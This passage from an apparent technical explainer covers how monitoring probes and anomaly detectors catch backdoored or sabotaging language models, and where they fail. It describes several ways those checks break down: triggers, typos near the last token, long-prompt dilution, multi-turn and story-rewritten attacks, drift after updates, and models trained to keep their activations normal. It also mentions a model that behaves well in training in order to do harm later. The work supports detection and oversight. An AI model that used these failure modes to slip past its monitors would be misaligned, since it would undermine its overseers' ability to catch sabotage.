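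Even with a perfect estimate of Σ, a large distance does not identify the cause, which could be a backdoor or just a topic missing from the trusted set.

### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by David Johnston and colleagues (2025), tests detectors on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B trained to answer correctly when the prompt names Alice and to use a faulty rule when it names Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* describes a version of the addition task in which Bob adds one to the first digit of the sum, so he believes that 12 + 14 = 36. Asked whether 12 + 14 = 57, the model should answer "false" for either character, although for Bob this correct answer comes from the faulty rule.

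The test simulates a supervisor who can check easy answers but not hard ones. The trusted set contained only Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The detectors had to pick out Bob's answers from a mix of both characters' answers to the hardest quarter.

The best average AUROC was 0.791 for Llama and 0.936 for Mistral, but those detectors also used the unlabeled test inputs before scoring them. This helps when the test set contains many of Bob's answers, because together they reveal a direction in which the test activations vary more than the trusted ones. It would not help catch a single anomaly the first time it occurred. Detectors that used only the trusted set averaged at best 0.762 for Llama and 0.852 for Mistral.

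The averages also hide large differences between tasks. The table gives the average over the detectors tried on each task, with the best result in brackets.

| Task | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---:|---:|
| Addition | 0.93 (1.00) | 0.86 (1.00) |
| Multiplication | 0.92 (1.00) | 0.89 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.49 (0.58) | 0.91 (0.99) |
| Which hemisphere a city is in | 0.52 (0.58) | 0.80 (0.95) |
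| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.53 (0.56) | 0.74 (0.96) |
| Positive or negative sentiment | 0.53 (0.74) | 0.49 (0.76) |
| Science questions | 0.42 (0.57) | 0.52 (0.64) |

Some detectors were perfect on arithmetic. On the other tasks, most did little better than guessing with Llama, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. The figures in brackets are also optimistic, because someone using a detector in practice would not know in advance which detector or model layer would work best.

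The detectors failed on Llama's science and hemisphere questions because Llama never properly learned Bob's rule for them, so there was little or no anomaly to find. Llama did learn the rules for city populations and sentiment, but the detectors still mostly failed on those.

The science questions were also flawed because more than 99% of the easy statements were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. Even Alice's normal answers in the test set therefore differed sharply from those in the trusted set, and a detector could flag that harmless difference and miss Bob's answers. Llama's average of 0.42 is below 0.5, so Alice's answers tended to look slightly more anomalous than Bob's.

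### Did the detectors find the mechanism or the name?

In an earlier version of these datasets, every correct answer came with the name "Alice" and every faulty one with "Bob". The trusted set contained only Alice, so a detector could succeed by flagging any prompt without her name. Even a detector that used only the model's activations could do this, because they also encode the name. This is similar to how the X-ray software learned to recognise chest drains.

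Johnston and colleagues therefore trained the models on 16 names that behave like Alice and 16 that behave like Bob. The trusted set used four of the Alice-like names, and the test set used twelve other names of each kind, so an unfamiliar name no longer indicated Bob. Detection using Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations became worse or stayed about the same on every task except modular addition. It became much worse on many tasks, so part of the earlier success had evidently come from the names.

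The new names probably did not remove the problem entirely. To answer as instructed, the model has to work out which group a name belongs to, and it may represent that group in its activations before it starts on the question. A detector could flag this representation without detecting the faulty calculation. On Mistral, the best detector scored 0.964 on questions where Alice and Bob give different answers and 0.926 where they give the same answer. It could therefore detect Bob even when his answer was right, which is the purpose of the method, but a detector that only recognized Bob-like names would also do this.

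A stricter test could use Bob-like names on a task where the model has learned no faulty rule. If the detector still raised an alarm, it would be responding to the name.

Trying many detectors did not provide much independent evidence either. Across tasks and layers, results for Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.97 with those for local outlier factor, which compares how crowded an input's surroundings are with how crowded its neighbours' surroundings are. The correlation was 0.99 with a detector that counts internal features never active on the trusted set. All three start from the same activations and mostly fail on the same tasks. Detectors that instead estimate how much each part of the model affects the answer were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.60. They were worse overall, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed. Simply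 combining the two kinds did not improve the results.

### What happens when the weights change slightly?

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Hugo Lyons Keenan and colleagues, 2026) detects anomalies by making small changes to a network's weights, without using its activations. The method assumes that inputs which depend on the same mechanism should be affected together when that mechanism is disturbed. If a network recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, a small change to the weights that handle wings will lower its confidence on many aeroplanes at once. A picture that it classifies as an aeroplane only because of a checkerboard trigger depends on other weights, so different weight changes should affect the network's confidence in it.

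The method has five steps:

1. Record the model's answer to the test input and treat it as the correct label. The aim is to explain what the model did, so the true answer isn't needed.
2. Change the weights slightly, many times. Each change moves them a little towards better performance on a sample of clean inputs, pulls them back towards their original values and adds random noise.
3. After each change, record the loss on the test input and on every trusted input. As before, a high loss means that the model gives the label a low probability.
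4. Measure how closely the test input's losses vary with those of each trusted input.
5. Average the results. A low average marks the test input as an anomaly.

In its basic form, the score is

score(*x*) = average over trusted inputs *z* of Cov[ℓ(*z*; *w*), ℓ(*x*; *w*)]

where ℓ is the loss and *w* stands for the changing weights. For *T* sets of weights, the covariance is

Cov = Σ (trusted loss − its average) × (test loss − its average) / (*T* − 1)

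The next table shows invented losses for one trusted input, one clean test input and one with a trigger.

| Weights | Trusted | Clean | Triggered |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First change | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Second change | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| Third change | 2 | 4 | 14 |
| Fourth change | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| **Covariance with trusted** | | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| **Correlation with trusted** | | 0.95 | 0.51 |

The triggered input has the higher covariance only because its loss varies widely. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found such variation in practice, possibly because backdoors are more easily disturbed than ordinary skills. They therefore normally use correlation, which divides out this variation. In this example, correlation correctly ranks the triggered input as less like the trusted one.

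They tested the method on BackdoorBench, a public collection of image models with backdoors. Its defence effectiveness rating is

rating = (fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on clean images + 1) / 2

with any negative fall counted as zero. Doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence against a backdoor that always works scores 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training images, the best version of the method averaged 0.93, and the next best defence averaged 0.83. That version used a relative of correlation that also penalises differences in the size of the swings. The one that simply averages correlations scored 0.89.

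A detector rated 0.93 can still raise many false alarms. Suppose a trigger always works, and a detector blocks 90% of triggered images but reduces accuracy on clean ones by 5 percentage points. Its rating is (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.925. If one image in 1,000 has the trigger, 10,000 images will produce about 9 true alarms and 500 false ones. The researchers chose the threshold that gave each detector its highest rating on the test images. This made the comparison fair, but it required knowing which images had triggers.

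When attackers had altered only 0.1% of the training images, the method scored 0.63 and the best competitor 0.59. Part of this drop may come from the scoring itself, because a defence has less to prevent when the backdoor often fails.

The results on language models were stronger. In one test, the model misbehaved if a short biography in the prompt indicated that the user was a software engineer. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.55, against 0.98 for the new method. This anomaly depended on the meaning of the text rather than on an odd codeword, so it probably changed the activations in a less obvious way.

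The method also separated Alice from Bob perfectly on addition. This doesn't settle the question about names, because the trusted and test questions were equally hard, the detector could compare all the test inputs with one another, and addition was already easy for older detectors.

### Why should a backdoor depend on different weights?

Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that a hidden backdoor must lie mostly in "flat" directions, in which changing the model's weights has little effect on its performance on trusted inputs. Even a small change in a "sharp" direction harms that performance, which would expose the backdoor.

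For small changes, the covariance between two inputs' losses is approximately

*g*ᵀ (*βH* + *γI*)⁻¹ *g*′

where *g* and *g*′ describe how each input's loss responds to each weight. *H* describes how sharply the trusted loss curves in each direction, *I* is the identity matrix, and *β* and *γ* control how far the weights may wander. If one input's loss responds only in sharp directions and the other's only in flat ones, the result is exactly zero.

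The argument makes several assumptions:

- The weights are at a minimum of the trusted loss, and the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Real networks have directions with no curvature at all, so the paper offers this part as geometric intuition.
- The changes are small enough for a straight-line approximation of the loss to be accurate.
- Clean and anomalous inputs respond in sufficiently different directions. They always overlap to some extent, so the researchers derived a weaker condition, in which a certain ratio must exceed 1. To do so, they assumed that any two inputs' losses rise or fall together in every direction.

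In a check of the weaker condition on a network with about 12,500 weights, the ratio was 1.15, only slightly above 1. A modern language model has billions of weights. The experiments on larger models are better evidence that the method works than the theory is.

The most doubtful assumption for AI safety is that normal and harmful behaviour depend on separate mechanisms. An attacker has good reason to keep a backdoor separate from the rest of the model. But a model that behaves well during training only because this helps it pursue some other goal later may use the same planning both to behave well and to do harm. Christiano hoped that a detector could tell these cases apart because the outputs would vary for different reasons, even if they involved the same parts of the model. The argument about flat directions gives little support to that hope, since the planning also matters to performance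 on trusted inputs.

Speed is a more practical limit. On a language model with 2 billion weights, the method took about 12 seconds per input, compared with 0.1 seconds for the activation detectors. On one with 8 billion, it took 26 seconds. The researchers suggest using a fast activation detector with a low threshold to select cases for the slower method. This would save much computing, but the slower method would never examine an anomaly that the first detector missed. An attacker may be able to cause such misses, because a model can be trained to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves.

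### Can a model detect changes to its own activations?

An engineer can also ask the model whether anything unusual is happening inside it. To test this method, researchers compute a vector that represents a concept, such as "bread", and add it to the model's activations without changing the text. They then ask the model whether it detects an injected thought, and can count hits and false alarms as in any injection test.

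*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) reports that in the original experiments, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time, with almost no false alarms. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that the models may have an internal anomaly detector, though perhaps one that works only for certain kinds of change.

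Adding a vector may make a model more likely to say "yes" to any question. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) finds that this bias can fully explain success on yes-or-no questions. But the bias would not help a model identify which of ten sentences the researchers had altered, and Llama 3.1 8B did this far better than chance, provided that they made the change in an early layer.

*A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used a similar test with ten positions and the option to answer "none". Three models found the altered position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing among the positions. They correctly answered "none" on 63% to 89% of the unaltered trials. Some results were much worse than these averages. When the researchers labelled the positions with digits in random order, Llama answered "none" on only 13% of unaltered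 trials, a false-positive rate of 87%. The researchers also used only the 300 concepts that had worked best in a preliminary test, so a randomly chosen concept would probably be harder to locate.

A model that can detect a change may not be able to tell what caused it. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third condition to the usual injection test, in which an unusual prompt pushed the model towards a concept but nobody altered its activations directly. Four open models often reported an injection anyway, even when the instructions told them to distinguish the two cases. They seem to have detected something odd without identifying its source. A verifier with this limitation could mistake a strange but harmless question for a fault inside the model.

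The models are not much better at identifying the anomaly. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that open models could detect that a concept had been injected but could not reliably identify it. They tended to guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

A model's denial is also weak evidence that nothing has changed. Macar and colleagues traced part of the detection process in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Many internal features respond weakly to an injected vector, and together they suppress a smaller group of "gate" features that otherwise promote the answer "no". When the researchers removed the activation direction that makes the model refuse requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model had evidently been processing information about many injections that it denied.

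Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, obtained a similar effect by changing only the prompt. Qwen-32B detected only 0.3% of injections by default. After it read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, it detected 39.9%, and false alarms rose by 0.6 percentage points. Signs of the injection were present in the model's middle layers but faded before they could affect the answer, so a probe in those layers might be a better detector than the model's own report.

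Training can make the reports much more reliable, but only for familiar kinds of change. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections. The best model detected 95.5% of injections of concepts it had not seen in training, and none of the seven reported injections in unaltered inputs. The researchers then tried vectors they had computed in other ways. One model detected about two thirds or more of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as its training vectors, but at most 9% of the rest, so a verifier could not rely on it to notice a new kind of change.

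The training also had side effects. Even without an injection, one model complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%. Models that could detect injections were easier to influence with them.

All these experiments test whether a model can detect vectors that researchers added from outside. A backdoor is part of the model's weights, so the experiments do not show that a model could report one.

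### When is an unusual mechanism harmful?

Even if a detector perfectly flagged every output that came from an unusual mechanism, someone would still have to find out whether the mechanism was harmful. In a podcast interview, Filan (2023) and Mark Xu, who worked with Christiano on the approach, discuss this step as one of the approach's core problems.

ARC's essay illustrates this problem with three reasons the diamond might appear safe: nobody tries to steal it, a clever defence stops a thief, or a thief takes it and tampers with the cameras. If the trusted set contains no attempted robberies, both the defence and the tampering are new. A detector may treat them as equally suspicious, although the defence is what the owner wants. The same would happen if a model solved a programming problem by a legitimate method that doesn't appear in the trusted set.

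Christiano argued that a system limited to familiar mechanisms could still be very useful, and that in some applications people could examine each unfamiliar case. But one reader commented on the AI Alignment Forum copy of the essay (paulfchristiano, 2022) that wanting a model to do things for unusual reasons is the typical important case. The reader has a point, since people value advanced models partly because they can find new solutions.

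The number of new but legitimate solutions limits how precise a detector of unusual mechanisms can be. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, of which 5 are sabotage and 200 use a new but legitimate method. A perfect detector flags all 205, so its precision is 5/205, or about 2.4%. Someone then has to examine the flagged outputs with a method that can distinguish sabotage from legitimate solutions.

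One remedy is to add each new method to the trusted set once somebody has checked it, so that the detector stops flagging it. This works only if the check is reliable. Lyons Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to one image model's trusted set, so that they made up 5% of it. AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 with simple averaging, and from nearly 1.00 to 0.88 with a version that compares each image with its closest class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect, so a mistaken approval mainly makes the detector worse at catching the fault that the reviewer missed.

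Christiano's proposal adds a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the clever defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A robber who fakes both readings has to interfere with each sensor, so their agreement no longer depends on the diamond. A detector could check whether the two readings still have their usual common cause, without considering how the diamond was kept safe. This would distinguish the defence from tampering, but it depends on the same missing definition of a reason, and ARC had mostly set the idea aside until it had that definition.

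Existing methods can sort anomalies by type, at least in simple cases. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that correlations between losses separated a model's two backdoors from each other and from normal behaviour. In an image model, the same technique formed separate groups for pictures with a trigger, pictures altered to fool the model, and photographs of house numbers, which the model had never been trained to recognise. A reviewer could examine a few cases from each group instead of every flagged output. However, the groups are unlabelled, and a single act of sabotage might not form its own group.

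## Which unusual readings from a model's internals are harmless or caused by the detector?

An unusual reading from inside a model often has an ordinary explanation. The user may have made a typo, or the developer may have updated the model without adjusting the probe that monitors it. Researchers have measured several of these effects closely enough to predict what each should look like, so a verifier can check for these specific causes.

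### Why does a typo disturb a probe?

David and colleagues, who tested the question about the capital of "Crance", also put typing errors into 100 ordinary prompts by replacing letters with their neighbours on the keyboard. At the altered token (a word or word fragment), the activation vector rotated by an average of 43 to 56 degrees, depending on the model and layer, but its length barely changed. About ten tokens later, the rotation was less than 15% of its original size.

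A rotation by an angle *θ* moves the tip of a vector of length *R* by

distance = 2*R* × sin(*θ*/2)

A 45-degree rotation moves an activation vector of length *R* by 0.77*R*, while a 7-degree rotation, about 15% as large, moves it by 0.12*R*. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries, so its score can change by at most this distance times the length of its weight vector. The largest possible change ten tokens after the typo is therefore about one-sixth as large as at the typo.

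Many probes read only the last token of the user's message, so typing errors near the end distort their readings most. On Llama 3.1 8B, a typo ten tokens before the end rotated the final activations by 4.7 degrees, while typing a slash instead of the final question mark rotated them by 26.4 degrees.

David and colleagues measured the effect on a working probe by adding an average of 3.3 small errors to each message, mostly near the end. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe's recall fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while its AUROC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925. A more complex classifier reading the same token lost a similar amount of recall, 12.5 percentage points, so the drop came from where the probe read the activations rather than from its simplicity.

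Their best remedy was to add the same passage of about 30 tokens after each user message and read the activations at the end of it. The model computes those activations from everything before them, so one misspelled word has little influence. The system then discards the passage and lets the model answer the original message. A probe retrained to read at this point had a recall of 98.65% on messages with errors, compared with 99.26% on clean ones. Training the original probe on misspelled messages helped less, raising its recall to 93.8%.

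Reading the whole message also works, but how the probe combines the readings matters. Three probes that read the whole message lost at most half a percentage point when the errors were near the end. When every second word had a typo, the probe that averaged over all tokens lost 16.8 points, more than twice as much as the probe that read only the last token. Probes that weighted some tokens more than others lost about 4 points.

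Typing errors are not always harmless. A language model compared the answers and judged that the intended meaning had survived in 94.6% of cases. But with a typo in every second word, Llama switched from refusing to complying on 20% of malicious prompts. A verifier that traces an odd reading to heavy misspelling should therefore still check what the user asked for.

Unfamiliar kinds of prompt can reduce a probe's performance more than typos do. When David and colleagues tested probes on datasets they had left out of training, AUROC fell from 0.998 to between 0.81 and 0.92, even with no errors added.

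### When an update moves the scores

A probe can also go wrong because the model it reads has changed. In the worst case Shire and Kim found, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%, and it at least doubled in 10 of their 18 comparisons. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison.

For example, suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to every score, the threshold is only 1.03 standard deviations above the new mean, and the probe flags 15% of them. Harmful prompts also score 1.3 higher, so AUROC doesn't change.

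The spread of the scores can change too. If the mean rises by only 0.8 but the standard deviation grows to 1.5, the threshold is (2.33 − 0.8) / 1.5 = 1.02 standard deviations above the mean, which again gives about 15%. Shire and Kim tested both explanations on 63 further combinations of update and layer. The false-positive rate had changed by more than a factor of 1.5 in 22 of them. A uniform shift predicted the change to within a factor of 1.5 in only 9 of those 22, compared with 17 when the change in spread was also included.

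Updating Mistral-7B-Instruct from version 0.1 to 0.2 had the opposite effect. The false-positive rate fell by about 95%, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%. This failure is more dangerous because a team that sees fewer false alarms may think the probe has improved.

Shire and Kim compared several ways to detect such damage without labelling new prompts. They counted an update as damaging if it changed the false-positive rate by a factor of two or more in either direction. The table covers 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, about two thirds of them damaged.

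| Check after the update | Damaged cases flagged | Undamaged cases flagged |
|---|---:|---:|
| See whether AUROC has dropped by 0.05 or to below 0.70 | 1.9% | 0% |
| Test whether the harmless scores have shifted in any way | 96.6% | 45.7% |
| Count stored harmless prompts that reach the threshold | 93.6% | 11.4% |
| Estimate that count from the scores' mean and spread | 91.8% | 10.2% |

The AUROC check fails because it ignores the threshold. The general shift test raises false alarms because it also responds to changes that don't affect scores near the threshold. If only one update in ten did damage, about four in five of its alarms would be false. Counting how many stored harmless prompts reach the threshold measures the false-positive rate directly, but only about 10 of 1,000 should reach it, so chance can noticeably change the result. Estimating the rate from the mean and spread of all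 1,000 scores performs about equally well.

A general measure of similarity between the old and new models is not a safe substitute for measuring the probe's false-positive rate. Between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, one such measure was at least 0.993 out of 1 at every layer tested, but the probe's false-positive rate roughly tripled. In another test, moving the same model to a different type of graphics processor slightly changed its activations at 16 of 17 layers but left the false-positive rate practically unchanged.

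Drift can also make a detector flag more harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Shire and Kim used XSTest, which includes 250 such prompts. In one middle layer, the Mistral update that caused the largest rise in false positives increased the share of these prompts flagged from 5.3% to 48.0%. These prompts probably score close to the threshold already, so a modest shift pushes many of them over it.

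Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts corrects the false-positive rate but does not make the probe better at detecting harm. After the worst update, recall with the new threshold was 35.1%, slightly below the 39.6% before the update.

Re-setting the threshold on live traffic, rather than on stored harmless prompts, is risky because a rise in genuine attacks then looks like drift. When harmful prompts increased from 1% to 5% of the traffic, one such method raised the threshold so far that recall fell to between 20% and 32%. Using stored harmless prompts kept recall between 35% and 72%.

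A different design may make probes less sensitive to updates. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) describe each prompt by the angles between its activations and those of several hundred fixed example prompts. If an update moves all the activations in a similar way, many of these angles should stay nearly the same. Probes trained on the angles kept more of their performance after updates than standard probes did. But the main measure was AUROC, which doesn't depend on a particular threshold, so a team would still have to check the threshold it uses.

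### Long inputs and Google's Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The work informed probes that Google has since deployed. The researchers trained most of the probes on short prompts and had the most trouble with harmful requests hidden in very long prompts, such as a few lines inserted among several collections of computer code.

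The simplest probe averages its score over all tokens. Suppose a harmful request has 50 tokens scoring +10 each, in a prompt of 900,000 tokens where the rest score −1. The average is −0.9994, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request. Taking the highest score instead would find the request, but any of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt could then raise a false alarm. If each token independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, 59% of harmless prompts of this length would set off the probe.

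The results show both problems. Long harmless prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of tokens | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| The same training, but using the highest scores | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
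| Learned weighting, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging scores over ten neighbouring tokens works because a real request usually raises several scores in a row, while averaging dilutes a stray high score on one token. Training on long prompts worked about as well but took 22 times the resources of training on short ones.

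Other changes in the input still caused errors. The ten-token probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of harmless questions about security, such as how a well-known data breach happened. It missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns of conversation and 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both kinds of attack but flagged twice as many of the harmless security questions.

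Kramár and colleagues therefore combined the two detectors. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes those with intermediate scores, about 8%, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower estimated error than either detector alone, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped, and it cost about one fiftieth as much as using the language model for everything. Passing a case on is a practical form of the "unresolved" verdict, but attacks with very low probe scores never reach the language model.

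### Very large activations that are normal

Some readings look extreme in almost every prompt. Most language models are transformers. In each layer of a transformer, an attention step lets every token draw information from itself and earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step then processes each token separately. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), Sun, Canziani and colleagues study two oddities of this design:

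- **Massive activations** are values hundreds or thousands of times larger than usual, in a few positions of a token's list of activations. They occur in only a few tokens.
- **Attention sinks** are tokens that receive much of the attention from later ones, whatever they mean.

Both are common at the first token of a prompt. In seven models from the Llama and Qwen families, at least 98% of vocabulary items produced massive activations when placed first, but rarely did elsewhere. Full stops and line breaks can produce them too.

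The first token has nothing before it, so its attention step can draw only on the token itself. This step then amounts to the same fixed transformation in every prompt, and it turns the activations towards one particular direction, *s*. A feed-forward step in an early layer amplifies that direction strongly. For the affected positions, its output is approximately

output ≈ *λ* × (*s* · *h*)²

Here *h* is the token's rescaled list of activations, *s* · *h* measures how far *h* points along *s*, and *λ* is a large constant. The output grows with the square of *s* · *h*, so a token with *s* · *h* = 0.9 gets an output 324 times as large as one with 0.05. The large values persist through the middle layers until a late layer cancels them.

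Attention sinks follow from the way a transformer rescales activations before each attention step. If two tokens have the activations (3000, 1, −2) and (3000, −2, 1), dividing each vector by its length gives almost exactly (1, 0, 0) for both. This nearly erases the differences between the tokens and makes them a stable, recognisable target for attention. A token's attention weights must add up to 1, and the model can put spare weight on this target.

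Researchers still disagree about details of the mechanism. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that massive activations appear abruptly in a single layer. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) traces them to one value in the input to a feed-forward step and reports that an approximation used in earlier explanations holds for only a few models.

Sun and colleagues call the overlap between very large activations and attention sinks largely an "architectural artifact". For an inspector, it is benign structure, because the large values really are in the model and any accurate instrument would detect them. But a model can work well without values this large. When the team trained a model with an extra rescaling step, its largest activation was 520, compared with 3,818 without the step. The model predicted text slightly better, and attention sinks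 were nearly as common.

These values can easily mislead an anomaly detector. If one activation is 3,818 and 4,095 others are about 1, the large one contributes more than 99.9% of the squared distance from zero. A detector that compares all tokens with a common average would flag the first token of nearly every prompt. It should compare first tokens with first tokens and line breaks with line breaks, so that it flags a first token only when the usual large values are missing. A probe that reads rescaled activations at a token with these large values may also miss a genuine anomaly, because little information about the particular prompt is left there.

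### Features in a network that has learned nothing

Sometimes the indication is a named concept, such as a report that a "deception" feature was active. Such names often come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions:

*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

Here *x* is the list of activations, and each *d* is a direction in the dictionary, called a feature. For any one token, nearly all the amounts *z* are zero. A language model examines the texts in which a feature is active and proposes a label. A further test measures how well that label predicts where else the feature will be active.

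Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on models with up to 6.9 billion weights and on copies whose weights they replaced with random numbers. The copies had learned nothing, but in many settings, especially with larger models, their features scored similarly to the trained models' features.

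The network in this control is random, so it cannot have learned anything the procedure finds there. The finding must come from the text, the network's basic design or the autoencoder.

A second control helped show where the features came from. Even a random network normally gives a word the same starting numbers every time, so an autoencoder can find a feature that is active on, say, the word "cat". Heap and colleagues removed this regularity by giving every token new random numbers each time it occurred. The labels' scores then fell to about chance.

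The random networks' features were therefore partly real, but they mostly described individual words. In trained models, features in later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, which may mean they represent more abstract concepts. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) also finds little similarity between the features of random and trained models. The control shows that a high score is weak evidence of learned concepts, but trained models may still have them.

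The autoencoder also needs a blank test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a real trained model but kept part of the autoencoder at or near its random starting values. These restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 for how well labels fitted their features, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, 0.69 against 0.72 for identifying given concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for making targeted changes to the model's answers.

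Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features to check which ones autoencoders recovered. In the more realistic of two versions, four types of autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can evidently rebuild activations well from the wrong features. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that changing the random starting values produces a partly different set of features. A verifier could check whether a suspicious feature also appears in a second autoencoder, although a feature that doesn't may still be real.

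Some tests do separate trained autoencoders from random ones. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes one in which researchers used features to control the part of a model that identifies who receives something in a sentence. An autoencoder with frozen random directions did markedly worse than trained ones.

A control can also support one part of a claim without supporting another. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) measures how additional training changes a model's activations. With a trained dictionary, the change was about 15.9 standard deviations from what random variation between training runs would produce. With a random dictionary, the figure was 16.4. The detection therefore does not depend on the trained dictionary, but the control does not support the names that dictionary assigns to the changed features. The study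 tried only one random dictionary, so another might give a different figure.

When a model is suspected of having a hidden behaviour, the original model without that behaviour is often a better control than a random network. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) examined twelve small models trained to have odd habits, such as an unusual interest in Italian food. Features related to the habit exceeded the noise level in only one of the twelve on general prompts, but on prompts about the habit's subject they exceeded it even in the original model. An inspector who tested only the altered models might have mistaken those features for evidence of the habit, when the prompts alone were enough to produce them.

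*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes turning such comparisons into a formal test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and standard analysis found "activity" related to human emotions. Similarly, the paper shows that a probe on a random language model could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. The words in a review carry some information about its tone, and a random network preserves some of it.

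The test applies the same method to the real network and to *B* randomised ones. If the real network gives a stronger result than all of them, the chance of this happening by luck is at most

1 / (*B* + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough to bring the chance that the real network scores highest by luck down to 1/21, or 4.8%. The size of the difference also matters. If a probe is right 90% of the time on the real network and 80% of the time on random ones, training accounts for only 10 percentage points of its accuracy.

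Verifiers can use blanks other than a model with random weights. Shuffling the labels shows how well a probe can score by fitting noise. Randomising a single layer tests whether the result depends on what that layer learned. A partly trained copy of the model can show when the property appeared during training.

None of these controls would show that a probe has learned a related property instead of the intended one. *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tested methods that predict whether a program written by a model is correct. Several methods still worked on a new set of problems, but largely because they detected which problems were hard for the model. They were much worse at telling a correct program from a faulty one for the same problem.

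A probe meant to detect whether programs are correct can have a good overall AUROC even if it detects only which problem each program is for. Suppose a model writes correct programs for one problem 90% of the time and for another 10% of the time. With equal numbers of programs for each problem, such a probe has an AUROC of 0.90. Among programs for the same problem, its AUROC is 0.50, no better than guessing. Comparing cases that differ in the property of interest but are otherwise alike avoids this error.

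### One probe alarm, step by step

Suppose a company uses a probe to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. When the company set the probe's threshold at 2.33, harmless prompts had an average score of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It has since updated the model. A user now asks how criminals broke into a particular company a few years ago, misspells a word and ends the question with a slash. The prompt scores 2.9. The ordered procedure for dismissal applies here, and its first step is to save a copy of the prompt, its activations, the model version and the threshold.

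To check whether scores have drifted, the verifier runs 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model. About 10 should reach the threshold, so a count of 9 would show no sign of drift. If 151 reach it, scores have probably risen by about 1.3, and raising the threshold to about 3.63 would restore the 1% false-positive rate. The flagged prompt scored 2.9, which is below the new threshold, so drift of that size is enough to explain the alarm.

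This does not show that the request was harmless, because a probe may miss more than half of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate, as some of Shire and Kim's probes did.

The verifier can **repeat the measurement** by running the same text through the same model and probe. The score should be almost identical, because the computation is nearly the same each time. A very different score would point to a temporary fault, such as a message that was cut short or a system that briefly loaded the wrong version of the model. A matching score rules out little else, because drift, typing errors and harmful intent would still be present in the second run.

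**Changed detector.** A language model that reads the text itself is a better second check than another probe on the same activations, which could share the drift. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, missed 8.6% of short attacks and flagged 14.1% of harmless security questions. Suppose that 10% of alarms like this one are genuine, the rest come from harmless security questions, and the two detectors make independent errors. At those error rates, a flag from Gemini would raise the chance that the alarm is genuine from 10% to about 42%, and no flag would lower it to about 1%.

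- If the language model judges the prompt harmless, the odds of a genuine attack change by a factor of 0.086 / 0.859 = 0.10, and the probability falls from 10% to 1.1%.
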